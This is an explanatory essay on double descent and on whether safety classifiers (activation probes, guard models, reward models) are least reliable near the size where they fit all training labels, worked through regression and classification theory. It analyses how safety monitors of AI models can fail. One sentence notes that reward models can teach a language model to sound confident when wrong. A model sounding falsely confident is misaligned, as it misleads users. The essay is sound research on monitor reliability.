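# Double descent and the reliability of safety classifiers near the interpolation threshold

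## Safety classifiers, fitting the training data, and the claim to be tested

Double descent is a pattern in machine learning. As a model grows, its error on new data falls, rises to a peak at about the size where the model can just fit its training data, and then falls again. The name dates from 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the effect to about three decades earlier. In linear regression, a proof gives the location and height of the peak.

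Safety classifiers are also learned models. They score text, or a language model's internal state, as harmful or harmless, and AI companies use the scores to decide which requests a model may answer. If double descent affects safety classifiers, one could perform worst at the size where it first gets every training example right and its training seems to have succeeded.

### Three kinds of safety classifier

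An activation probe is a classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the long list of numbers that the model computes at each layer for every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind uses these probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers run labelled prompts through the model, save the activations from one layer near the middle, and train a logistic regression or a small neural network to distinguish the attacks from the other prompts. The language model does not change. In the simplest case, a linear probe, training finds one weight for each activation in the list, and a prompt's score is the weighted sum averaged over its tokens. The system intervenes if a new prompt's score is above a chosen cut-off. The probe adds little computation,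 because the language model has to compute the activations anyway.

A guard model is a complete language model that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, to label text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical one. It takes a written safety policy together with a user's prompt or a model's response, and outputs a verdict of safe, unsafe or controversial, with a category of harm. The "controversial" label is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. The team trained the model on 1.19 million examples and released it in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

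Reward models are safety classifiers only in a looser sense, because they score everything people like or dislike about a response, harm included. The input is a prompt x with a response y, and the output is a single number r(x, y). As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the training data are usually comparisons in which an annotator preferred one response, y⁺, to another, y⁻. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns the two scores into a probability:

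P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts r so that the recorded preferences become probable. Nobody has to say how good a response is in absolute terms, since only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Developers then use the score to train another language model. Guard models can do the same job: the Qwen Team also used Qwen3Guard as a training signal of this kind.

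Probes and guard models can miss something harmful or raise a false alarm on something harmless. These errors have very different consequences, and developers weigh them differently. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards diverted almost all biology queries to a less capable model because misuse in biology could be catastrophic (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). They also diverted people asking about lab results or symptoms. A retrained classifier cut these diversions by about 85% in August. Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, give most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic when they set their cut-off. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) point out that a monitor that blocks too many conversations makes the service unusable. They allow their probe to flag at most 5% of a set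 of difficult but harmless validation conversations, and at that setting it catches 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test data.

Errors in a reward model are harder to notice because they don't block anything. Annotators may prefer a confident answer that happens to be wrong, and a reward model trained on their choices will score confidence highly. The next language model trained with that reward model then learns to sound confident.

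Both kinds of failure depend on the cut-off, so researchers often report AUROC, which doesn't require one. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) use 1 minus AUROC, which they call probe error.

### Fitting the training data

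Training error is a model's error on the examples used to train it. Test error is its error on examples kept out of training, and only test error matters once a classifier is in use. A model can have zero training error and still do no better than chance on test examples, as a small example shows.

Suppose we have five measurements, at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The true relation is y = x, but somebody recorded the middle value as 1 instead of 0. This wrong entry is label noise, a term that also covers labels annotators would disagree on. We fit polynomials of rising degree to the five points by least squares, which means that for each degree we choose the curve with the smallest average squared error. Each polynomial has more adjustable numbers than the last, and so more capacity, which is the range of patterns a model can fit.

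| Curve | Adjustable numbers | Training error (mean squared) | Miss at x = 0.5 | Miss at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 2.16 | 0.30 | 2.8 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Parabola | 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| Degree four | 5 | 0 | 0.70 | 10 |

A cubic, with four adjustable numbers, gives the same curve as the parabola here. Training error falls down the table, while the error on new points falls and then rises. The constant is too simple to follow the data. The straight line is flexible enough to follow the trend but not to fit the wrong label, which only makes the line 0.2 too high everywhere. With five adjustable numbers, exactly one polynomial passes through all five points: y = x + (x² − 1)(x² − 4)/4. Fitting the wrong label in the middle bends the curve elsewhere, so although that label was off by only 1, the polynomial gives 13 at x = 3, where the true value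 is 3.

A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels. The interpolation threshold is the smallest size at which a model can do this. Below it, no setting of the parameters brings the training error to zero (*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, 2026). In the example, the threshold is five adjustable numbers, one for each point. That count holds for regression of this kind, but a classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a line, which can be easier. For neural networks, researchers usually find the threshold by training networks of different sizes and measuring the training error.

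The fall and rise in the table is the classical U-shaped curve, and for decades the standard advice was to choose the model size at the bottom of the U. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains the curve as a trade-off between bias, the systematic error of a model too simple for its task, and variance, how much a fitted model would change with a different training sample. Increasing capacity lowers bias and raises variance.

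The double-descent curve starts with the same U and then continues past the threshold. With six or more adjustable numbers, infinitely many polynomials pass through the five points. Some swing widely between the points and others stay smooth, so the test error depends on which one the training procedure picks. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) extends a similar polynomial exercise far past the threshold, where the test error falls again. OpenAI offers a similar intuition for neural networks. At the threshold, effectively only one model fits the training data, and forcing it to fit even slightly noisy labels ruins its predictions everywhere else. A larger network can fit the data in many ways, some of them good, and ordinary training tends to find a good one, for reasons OpenAI's researchers say they do not yet understand.

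### The claim

The claim to be tested is that, among safety classifiers trained on the same data by the same method and differing only in size, the least reliable is the smallest one that fits all the training labels. If so, a somewhat smaller or somewhat larger classifier would be safer.

"Lowest" has to mean lowest among classifiers of similar capacity, because a classifier with almost no capacity does little better than guessing, and nobody proposes using one as a remedy. The constant in the table is also useless, even though its error of 2.8 at x = 3 is far smaller than the degree-four curve's.

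If the claim is right, a team that enlarges its classifier until the training mistakes disappear, then stops there to limit costs, would stop at the worst size. Testing the claim requires measurements on both sides of the threshold and a record of the training error to show where the threshold is. A test error that falls steadily as classifiers grow counts against the claim only if the sizes tested cross the threshold.

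### What "size" can mean

In studies of safety classifiers, "size" can refer to the number of trainable parameters in the classifier, the size of the underlying language model, or the number of labels. The claim means something different in each case.

A classifier's trainable parameters are the closest counterpart to the adjustable numbers in the polynomial example. Probes have far fewer of them than the models they monitor have parameters. Wu and Wei train two probes on a language model with 7 billion parameters. One uses a single layer at the last token and has 3,584 weights, and the other uses every layer and has 100,352. The probe of Alfano and colleagues has about 350,000 trainable parameters and uses a frozen model with 501 billion. Some guard models also train only a small set of parameters. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) starts from a model with 0.6 billion parameters and fine-tunes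 it with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. For such a classifier, the size of the base model is a poor guide to how many parameters training could adjust.

Even a correct count of trainable parameters is only a rough guide to where a classifier falls on the double-descent curve. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) argues that for decision trees, boosting and linear regression, the usual double-descent plots add parameters in one way up to a point and in a different way after it. Plotted against a measure of the effective number of parameters, the curves become ordinary U shapes. Someone who picks a model by its raw size can still encounter the peak, but two classifiers with equal parameter counts may be at different points on the curve.

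When most people call a system large, they mean its underlying language model. Wu and Wei place probes on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A larger model usually has longer activation vectors, so a linear probe on it has more weights and can fit more labels. Its activations also carry different information, and may place harmful and harmless requests further apart. A peak in error at some model size would mean that, for a given set of labels, probes monitor models near that size less reliably. A smooth improvement would be hard to interpret, because better activations might hide a peak caused by the extra weights.

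Increasing the number of labels moves a classifier in the opposite direction. Almost any probe with thousands of weights can fit 32 labels, but fitting them all gets harder as labels accumulate, until the probe can no longer do it. A classifier of fixed size therefore starts out beyond its threshold and drops below it as the data grow. The claim then becomes that, over some range, more labelled data makes the classifier worse. For least-squares regression with 3,584 weights, that range would lie around 3,584 labels, well within the 32 to one million labels that Wu and Wei cover. Guard models also differ in their amount of training data. *TRACE* (2026) compares two that started from the same model with 8 billion parameters, one trained on 1.19 million examples and the other on 2.80 million.

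A classifier can cross the peak in any of these ways. OpenAI's researchers found peaks in neural networks when they enlarged the network, added data, or trained for longer.

### What a peak needs

A double descent peak can appear only if the classifier can get near the interpolation threshold. A probe with 350,000 parameters, trained on more than a million labelled passages, may never fit them all. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) notes that modern neural networks are often big enough to fit even randomly assigned labels. A guard model with billions of parameters may therefore already be past its threshold. The question is where real safety classifiers fall relative to the threshold.

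The training data must also contain noise for the model to fit. OpenAI reports that the peak is most prominent when researchers add wrong labels on purpose, and that without them it is smaller and easy to miss. Safety data do contain some noise. The Qwen Team had several language models vote on the labels, and acknowledges that errors remained in the training data, which it then tried to reduce. Preference labels have a deeper problem, since two reasonable annotators may disagree without either making a mistake. However, Alfano and colleagues leave a passage unlabeled when their automated judge cannot settle on a label, which should remove many of the doubtful cases. Measurements are needed to determine how much noise remains after such cleaning and whether it is enough to produce a visible peak.

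The last condition is that training does little to stop the classifier from fitting the noise. Regularisation is any pressure towards simpler solutions during training, such as a penalty on large weights. OpenAI describes the peak in networks trained without regularisation and without early stopping (ending training before the fit is complete). Wu and Wei fit their single-layer probes with a penalty on large weights, as is common practice. How much of the claim applies to the classifiers that companies run depends on how strong such a penalty must be before the peak disappears, and whether ordinary settings are already that strong.

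## Why linear regression does worst when parameters equal examples

Linear regression without a penalty meets all of these conditions when its labels are noisy, and it is simple enough that we can calculate the peak. It also resembles a linear probe, since both compute a weighted sum of their inputs. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the peak to 1989 experiments on classifiers trained by linear regression, and to a proof by physicists a year later.

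### The fit on either side of the threshold

Suppose we have n training examples, each with p input numbers and one label. We write the inputs as the rows of a matrix X, with n rows and p columns, and the labels as a list y. The labels follow

y = Xβ + ε,

where β holds the p true weights and ε holds the noise, one independent value per example with mean zero and variance σ². Training has to produce an estimate β̂ from X and y alone.

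When p is below n, there are more equations than unknowns, and in general no set of weights satisfies them all. Least squares then gives

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

When p is above n, infinitely many sets of weights fit every label exactly. The minimum-norm solution is the shortest of them, meaning the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum:

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Both expressions are cases of one formula, β̂ = X⁺y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which extends the matrix inverse to matrices that have no inverse. At p = n, exactly one set of weights fits the data, and both expressions give those weights.

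When the weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the shortest exact solution without an explicit penalty on length. It changes the weights in small steps that reduce the training error, and in linear regression each step adds a multiple of Xᵀ(y − Xβ̂), a weighted sum of the training examples' input vectors. The weights therefore remain a combination of those vectors throughout training, and only one exact solution has that form. Any other exact solution gives the same training predictions, so it differs from this one by a vector at right angles to every training input. By Pythagoras's theorem, adding such a vector makes the solution longer. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, use this argument to prove that gradient descent from zero, with small enough steps, converges to the minimum-norm solution.

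In *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) note that training ends at the exact solution nearest to its starting weights. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the directions at right angles to the data a frozen subspace. Training never changes the weights in those directions, so large random starting values remain and add to the test error.

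### How a small singular value amplifies noise

A linear regression with two weights and two training examples shows the mechanism. Suppose both true weights are 1 and the examples have inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The correct labels are 1 and 1.1, but the second is recorded as 1.2. The only weights that fit both recorded labels are 1 and 2, so an error of 0.1 in a label causes an error of 1 in a weight. The error is ten times larger because the examples differ only by 0.1 in their second input, and the second weight multiplied by 0.1 must equal the whole difference between the labels.

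If we add a third example with inputs (0, 1) and the correct label, 1, no weights fit all three labels any more. Least squares then gives weights of about 1.05 and 1.00, so the wrong label does little damage even though it is still in the data.

The singular value decomposition extends this to any number of weights. It describes X by pairs of directions. Each pair has a unit vector v_k in the space of inputs, a unit vector u_k in the space of examples, and a singular value s_k, which measures how much the training inputs vary along v_k. In these terms the fitted weights are

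β̂ = Σ (1/s_k)(u_k·y) v_k,

with the sum running over the nonzero singular values. Substituting y = Xβ + ε splits this into a part that comes from the true weights and a part that comes from the noise:

Σ (1/s_k)(u_k·ε) v_k.

The fit therefore multiplies the noise along each direction by 1/s_k. In the example with two training points, the singular values are about 1.42 and 0.07, so noise along the weaker direction grows about fourteenfold.

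The remaining step is to show that the smallest singular value is lowest when p = n. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) proves, without any assumption about how the data arise, that adding an input column never raises the smallest singular value while p is below n and never lowers it once p has reached n. So if the noise multiplier has a peak, it is at p = n.

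When inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the smallest singular value away from the threshold is roughly the gap between √n and √p, a result known as the Bai–Yin law. With 100 weights, it is about 2.9 at 50 examples, 0.5 at 90 and 4.1 at 200. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) uses this law to link the peak to training by gradient descent.

Linear regression does worst when parameters equal examples because the examples overlap. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) considers what one more example adds to n existing ones in a model with p weights. The new input vector has a squared length of about p, but only about p − n of that lies outside the directions that earlier examples cover. With 100 weights, the 51st example has about half of its squared length in new directions, and the 100th has only about a hundredth. The 100th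 example therefore gives the model one more label to fit exactly but almost no new variation to fit it with. Further examples add no new directions and strengthen the existing ones.

### The exact error

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, turn this into an exact formula for any finite n and p. They assume that every input is an independent draw from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The excess error, which is the expected squared error on new data beyond the unavoidable σ², is then the squared distance between β̂ and β. Let r² be the sum of the squared true weights, which is also the excess error of a model that always predicts zero.

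When p is greater than n, the model can learn only about the n directions its training inputs span. On average, a random n-dimensional subspace of a p-dimensional space captures a fraction n/p of β's squared length, so the fit loses r²(1 − n/p) of the signal.

The noise adds to this. To fit the noise on one example without disturbing its fit to the others, the model has to change its weights along the part of that example's input vector that no other example shares. The shorter this part is, the larger the change has to be. Its squared length averages p − n + 1, and the reciprocal of its squared length averages 1/(p − n − 1), which is larger than 1/(p − n + 1) because the average of a reciprocal is larger than the reciprocal of the average. Each of the n examples contributes σ² times 1/(p − n − 1).

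When p is below n, the fit loses no signal, and the same argument applies to the columns of X instead of its rows. The excess error is therefore

- σ²p/(n − p − 1) for p below n − 1, and
- r²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1) for p above n + 1.

When the number of parameters p is within one of the number of examples n, the expected error is infinite. Each fit has a finite error, but there is a small chance that one example's input vector is almost a linear combination of the others, and the error in those cases is large enough to make the average infinite.

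The table gives the formula's values for a model with 100 weights, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25.

| Examples (n) | Lost signal | Noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| 74 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 2.60 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 99 to 101 | – | – | infinite |
| 102 | 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 110 | 0 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| 126 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
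| 200 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Going from 50 to 90 examples more than triples the error, although the extra examples are as good as the first ones. The model needs 135 examples to do better than it did with 50. Between 75 and 125 examples, it does worse than a model that always predicts zero. Researchers call this pattern sample-wise double descent because the number of samples changes while the model stays the same size.

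The peak is not just an artefact of averaging over a few very bad cases. Nakkiran simulated regressions with 1,000 weights and much less noise (r² = 1 and σ² = 0.01), and the average error over 50 runs closely followed the theoretical curve. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives how the error varies between training sets and uses the resulting confidence intervals to confirm that more data can make the fit worse.

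Less noise narrows the bad region. In Nakkiran's setting, the approximate formula gives an error that falls until about 900 examples, where it is 0.19, and exceeds the error of predicting zero only between about 990 and 1,010. Hastie and colleagues give the general rule for large models in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio, S = r²/σ². If S is above 1, the fit is worse than predicting zero when n lies between p(1 − 1/S) and p(1 + 1/S). If S is 1 or less, every interpolating fit is worse than predicting zero.

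We can apply this rule to Wu and Wei's single-layer probe, which has 3,584 weights. If its activations were independent and equally variable, and S were 4 as in the table, an unpenalized least-squares probe would be worse than useless between about 2,700 and 4,500 labels. If S were 100, that range would be about 70 labels wide. Real activations are neither independent nor equally variable, so these figures only indicate how strongly the peak's width depends on label quality.

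The same formulas give a peak in test error when we fix the data and add weights. Hastie and colleagues attribute the fall in error past the peak to a shorter weight vector. With more columns in X, the model can fit the same labels using more weights, so each weight can be smaller, although the model still fits the noise. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) separates the information about label noise that a model stores from the part that affects its predictions. Every interpolating model stores the same amount, but the amount that affects predictions peaks at the threshold. Training error is zero for all of these models, so we cannot use it to detect this difference.

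### Three ingredients

The Gaussian assumption makes the formulas exact, but the peak doesn't depend on it. *Double Descent Demystified* works with any data set and writes the part of the prediction error that blows up, for a new input x, as

Σ (1/s_k)(x·v_k)(u_k·e).

Here e is the residual of the best possible linear model, whatever part of the training labels even that model gets wrong. Each term in the sum is a product, so three things have to coincide before the error becomes large:

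- The training inputs vary only slightly in some direction, which makes 1/s_k large.
- The new input has a sizeable component in that same direction.
- The residuals on the training labels line up with it, so that the fitted weight there is wrong.

The post tests this on three real data sets (house prices in California, the progression of diabetes, and life expectancy by country) and one synthetic one. With plain linear regression, test error rises sharply on all four where the number of examples equals the number of weights. It then removes the ingredients one at a time.

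Deleting every singular value below a cut-off removes the weak directions, and the peak shrinks or disappears. A ridge penalty, which penalizes large weights, has a similar effect. Projecting the test inputs onto the directions in which the training data vary most also shrinks or removes the peak, although the fitted weights are as wrong as before. To remove the third ingredient, the post fits a linear model to the entire data set and replaces the labels with that model's predictions, so that a perfect linear fit exists. The peak again disappears. This is consistent with the exact formula, which for σ² = 0 reduces to r²(1 − n/p) and falls steadily to zero as n approaches p.

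The residual e includes mistakes in the labels, any part of the true relation that isn't linear, and any part that depends on inputs the model doesn't have. Careful labelling alone therefore can't remove the residuals from a least-squares probe trained on labels of 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, because a weighted sum of activations won't equal exactly 0 or 1 on every prompt.

### When the second descent goes lower than the first

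A very large model can still do worse than a small one. In the post's life-expectancy data, the test error stays high beyond the peak. This can happen because, as p grows with n and r² fixed, the noise term in the formula shrinks but the lost signal r²(1 − n/p) rises towards r². Hastie and colleagues find that when the model has every relevant input and r² stays fixed, the lowest error is always below the threshold.

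Large models can outperform small ones when the small ones leave out part of the signal. Belkin and colleagues study a model that uses only p of the D inputs that matter. The omitted inputs act as additional noise, and fitting the model near the threshold amplifies this noise along with the rest. Adding an input therefore both supplies signal and removes noise.

Whether the best model lies below or beyond the threshold depends on the order in which inputs are added. Belkin and colleagues plot a case with 40 examples, 100 inputs, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. If the inputs are added in random order, the best model below the threshold uses no inputs and has an excess error of 1. Using all 100 inputs lowers the error to 0.63, so the second descent reaches a lower error than the first. They contrast this with a "prescient" order, in which the most useful inputs come first and their squared weights fall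 off as 1/j². There, their formula gives an excess error of about 0.08 with 14 inputs, and no model beyond the threshold gets below about 0.40. *Double Descent* (2024) says that for the second descent to win, "you need some dross among the sequence of models."

Ullah and Welsh (2024), in *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models*, find a similar division when the added inputs are pure noise. With 50 examples, a model below the threshold is best when 25 inputs are relevant, but the lowest error comes after the peak when 50 or 75 are. They attribute the second descent to the noise inputs shrinking the estimated weights towards zero, much as a ridge penalty does. Adding pure-noise examples has the same effect, so it can produce a second descent even in a model with fewer weights than examples.

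Hastie and colleagues also describe a case in which test error beyond the threshold keeps falling as inputs are added. The label depends on a few hidden quantities, and each input is a separate noisy measurement of them, so adding inputs averages out the noise. This may be the closest of these models to a probe on a language model, if many activations carry overlapping information about whether a request is harmful. A probe past the peak would then improve by reading more layers. But if one layer already holds most of the useful information, the case is closer to the prescient order, and a smaller probe may be better.

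### Where the peak moves or doubles

The number of weights predicts where the peak falls only if the inputs vary about equally in every direction. *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2025) studies a recurrent network whose internal connections stay fixed while training adjusts only the output weights, much like a probe on a frozen model. The peak depends on how many directions the features vary substantially in, compared with the number of examples. In this network, the variation falls off so quickly across directions that there are few such directions, and the test error shows no peak where the number of weights equals the number of examples.

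According to *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026), there is a single peak when inputs vary equally in all directions, because all the directions become fragile at the same point. When the variances fall into well-separated groups, each group can have its own peak, and patterns of zeros in the input matrix can add more.

The peak can occur even where the model cannot fit its training data. Li and Sonthalia (2023), in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, prove this for two simple cases. In one, some of the training inputs vary in all directions and the rest lie along a single fixed line. The examples on the line give no information about the other directions, so the peak comes roughly when the number of varied examples equals the number of weights. If half of the examples are varied, a model with 100 weights does worst at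 about 200 examples. Safety data padded with near-copies of one prompt might behave similarly.

Their other case has noise in the inputs and a ridge penalty of strength μ². The test error peaks at p/n = 1/(1 + μ²), which for μ = 1 again means twice as many examples as weights. In both cases the test error peaks while the training error is still above zero, which is evidence against using the point where training error reaches zero as a warning sign.

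A nonlinear model's test error can peak twice, for different reasons. In *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020) pass D input numbers through P fixed random units and train only the weights on the units' outputs. As the number of examples grows, the test error can peak when that number equals D and again when it equals P.

The peak at D is the same one that occurs in linear regression. It appears here because each unit's response is partly linear, and the linear parts can vary in only D independent directions, however many units there are. This peak comes entirely from label noise, and the nonlinear part of the responses dampens it, so it stands out only when the noise is heavy. In their calculations it is visible at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2 but not at 2. The peak at P comes from both label noise and the random choice of units, to which the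 fit is very sensitive at that point, so it persists even with clean labels. It takes longer to form during training because it comes from weaker directions, which gradient descent learns slowly.

They also found both peaks in small neural networks whose weights were all trained on noisy data. A probe that is itself a small network could therefore perform badly in two ranges of labeled examples, one near the length of the activation vector and another near the probe's total number of trainable parameters.

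## What changes when a linear model predicts labels or preferences

The peak at p = n occurs when a linear model has to match exact numbers. A safety classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a cut-off, and developers usually train it with logistic loss, which sets no target value for the score. These two differences move the threshold to a different number of labels and lower the peak.

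### Logistic loss and separable data

Let harmful training examples have the label y = +1 and harmless ones y = −1, and let the classifier's score be the weighted sum w·x. An example's margin is m = y(w·x), which is positive when the score has the same sign as the label.

Least squares minimises (1 − m)², so an example with a margin of 3 costs as much as one with a margin of −1, although the classifier is right about the first and wrong about the second. Logistic loss is

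log(1 + e^(−m)),

the negative logarithm of the probability σ(m) that the classifier gives to the recorded label. It costs 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 1.31 at a margin of −1, and it keeps falling as the margin grows.

A linear classifier interpolates its training data when its weights give every example a positive margin, and the data are separable if such weights exist. Doubling these weights doubles every margin and lowers every loss, so no finite weights are best, and the weights grow for as long as training continues. If the data are not separable, larger weights eventually add more loss on the misclassified examples than they remove on the rest, so training converges to finite weights.

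The growth is slow. With a single example whose input is 1, the weight w rises at a rate of about e^(−w), so w is roughly the logarithm of the training time t. Going from a weight of 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as long as reaching 10 did. Zhao's general result is that the length of the weight vector grows like log t while its direction converges.

The direction converges because the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the weight updates. Once margins are large, an example with margin m has a loss of about e^(−m), so an example with a margin of 10 affects the weights about 22,000 times as much as one with a margin of 20. Training therefore turns the boundary away from the closest examples. In the limit, the weights reach the maximum-margin direction, which puts the closest example as far from the boundary as possible. This is the direction of the shortest weight vector that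 gives every example a margin of at least 1, whereas the minimum-norm solution of the previous section, applied to labels of ±1, is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of exactly 1.

### Where the threshold lies

A linear classifier can fit more labels than it has weights because each label imposes an inequality, which is easier to satisfy than an equation. Huang and Yang (2020), in *Large scale analysis of generalization error in learning using margin based classification*, trace the case of purely random labels to Thomas Cover, who solved it in 1965 with a counting argument.

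Take n points in p dimensions, with no special alignment among them, and let C(n, p) be the number of ways to label them that a flat boundary through the origin can produce. Now add a point. Every existing labelling extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways only if a boundary that produces it can also pass through the new point, and such boundaries have one fewer dimension to move in. So

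C(n + 1, p) = C(n, p) + C(n, p − 1).

For three points in a plane, this gives 6 of the 8 possible labellings. In general, the share of separable labellings equals the probability of getting at most p − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. At n = 2p that probability is exactly one half.

For a probe with 3,584 weights, the threshold is 7,168 random labels. The probability that the probe can fit random labels drops abruptly near this threshold, from 98% at 7,000 labels to 2% at 7,340. Under squared loss, the same probe's threshold is 3,584 labels, whatever their values.

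Labels that follow a real pattern stay separable for longer. Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, prove where the threshold falls for Gaussian inputs when n and p are both large. It is at

p/n = min over t of E[min(0, H + tV)²],

where H is a standard Gaussian variable and V is an example's label times the component of its input along the true weights. With random labels, V is as often negative as positive, the best t is 0, and the formula returns Cover's value of one half. With informative labels, V is usually positive, so a positive t lowers the average and the threshold moves to more examples.

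One of the two data models suits a probe. It treats harmful and harmless activations as two round Gaussian clouds of equal spread. Under this model, a probe can fit more labels on a layer that separates harmful from harmless requests better. If the clouds' centres are two standard deviations apart, the best possible classifier has a 16% error rate, and the formula gives a threshold of 3.7 labels per weight, or about 13,300 labels for our probe. At four standard deviations, the best possible error rate is 2.3% and the threshold rises to 20.7 labels per weight, or about 74,000 labels.

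Correlated activations do not change whether data are separable, since the weights can undo any invertible stretching or mixing of the inputs. They do affect training, because using a direction in which the activations hardly vary requires very large weights, and a training run may end long before the weights reach that size.

### The predicted error curves

Deng and colleagues study how test error changes as the classifier grows. As in the regression model of Belkin and colleagues, the classifier uses only the first p of d features, so a larger one has more weights and more signal. They consider a linear rule, under which every feature adds the same amount of signal, and a polynomial rule, under which each later feature adds less. In their other data model, all inputs come from a single Gaussian distribution and the label is random, with a probability that depends on the true score through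 the logistic function.

The predicted error follows the classical U shape below the threshold, reaches a cusp at the threshold, and falls again immediately afterwards. The researchers checked this by averaging 500 runs of gradient descent on synthetic data. The simulated error follows the theoretical curve, and once the data are separable, gradient descent performs the same as the maximum-margin classifier.

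As in regression, whether the second descent goes lower than the first depends on the order of the features. The best classifier is always beyond the threshold under the linear rule, but it can be below the threshold under a steep polynomial rule.

The cusp can be small. One of their simulated cases has two clouds, 200 training examples and 600 equally useful features, with the centres four standard deviations apart when all features are included. Their formulas for logistic loss put the threshold at about 74 features, where the test error is 37%. The squared-loss formulas in Kini and Thrampoulidis (2020), *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification*, give an error of 34% at 74 features but 50% at 200 features, where p = n. With all 600 features, the errors are 9% for logistic loss and 11% for squared loss.

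Deng and colleagues also report that more training data can increase the error. In an example with the polynomial rule, classifiers with p near 0.4d did best with d/3 training examples and worst with d. This comparison may not be fair, because in their version of the polynomial rule the signal in the first p features depends on p/n. At p = 0.4d, those features hold 79% of the total squared signal with d/3 examples but only 49% with d. Under the linear rule, the signal depends only on p/d, and more data lowered the error at every model size.

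The same question matters when a probe's layer is fixed and its labelled data grow. The table shows the results of applying both sets of formulas to a probe with 3,584 weights, using the clouds whose best possible error is 2.3%. Neither loss penalizes large weights.

| Labels | Test error, squared loss | Test error, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10.9% | 9.9% |
| 3,584 | 50% | 7.0% |
| 7,168 | 9.1% | 6.2% |
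| 35,840 | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| 74,300 | 2.6% | 4.8% |

The squared-loss probe's error has the familiar peak at 3,584 labels. The logistic probe's error never rises on the way to its own threshold, in the last row, but it improves slowly. Between 7,168 and 74,300 labels it falls by less than a quarter, while the squared-loss probe's error comes close to the best possible. In this model, at least, extra labels can make a classifier worse with squared loss but not with logistic loss.

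### Which loss does better, and where

*Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) compares the two losses on less idealised inputs. Each example has d randomly drawn hidden variables, and its label is the sign of a weighted sum of them. The classifier receives only p random nonlinear features of these variables and is trained on 3d examples. The calculation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that does not give a proof, but simulations with d = 200 match it closely.

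With a very weak ridge penalty, squared loss peaks at p = n and logistic loss peaks where the data become separable. The peaks appear even though every label in this experiment is correct, because a finite set of random features cannot reproduce the labelling rule exactly. The remainder acts as noise, as it does in regression.

Logistic loss has lower error than squared loss except in a small region around the logistic peak, both with the weak penalty and with the best penalty for each size. The advantage can be slight. With very many features and the best penalty, the error is about 16% for logistic loss and 17% for squared loss. Kini and Thrampoulidis find that the two losses perform almost identically below the logistic threshold and that logistic loss is always better when p exceeds n. For some data, though, squared loss at its best p outperforms logistic loss at its best p.

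With squared loss, a linear classifier can also reach zero training mistakes at a smaller size than the one where test error peaks. This happens because it can put every training example on the correct side before its scores equal the labels exactly. In simulations by Kini and Thrampoulidis, training mistakes reach zero at a size below p = n. With logistic loss and training to convergence, test error peaks at the size where training mistakes first reach zero.

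### Why the peak has a ceiling

In regression, the expected error at the threshold is infinite because it depends on the length of the error in the weight vector. Classification error depends only on the direction of the weights, since multiplying every score by the same positive number changes no predicted label. At worst, noise makes that direction unrelated to the true one, and a classifier choosing between two equally common classes is then wrong half the time. The corresponding limit for AUROC is 0.5.

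With squared loss, the test error reaches this ceiling. Kini and Thrampoulidis show that as p approaches n, the ratio of noise to signal in the weights grows without limit, so the error tends to one half however strong the signal is. At p = n, a probe is therefore no better than guessing, even on a very informative layer.

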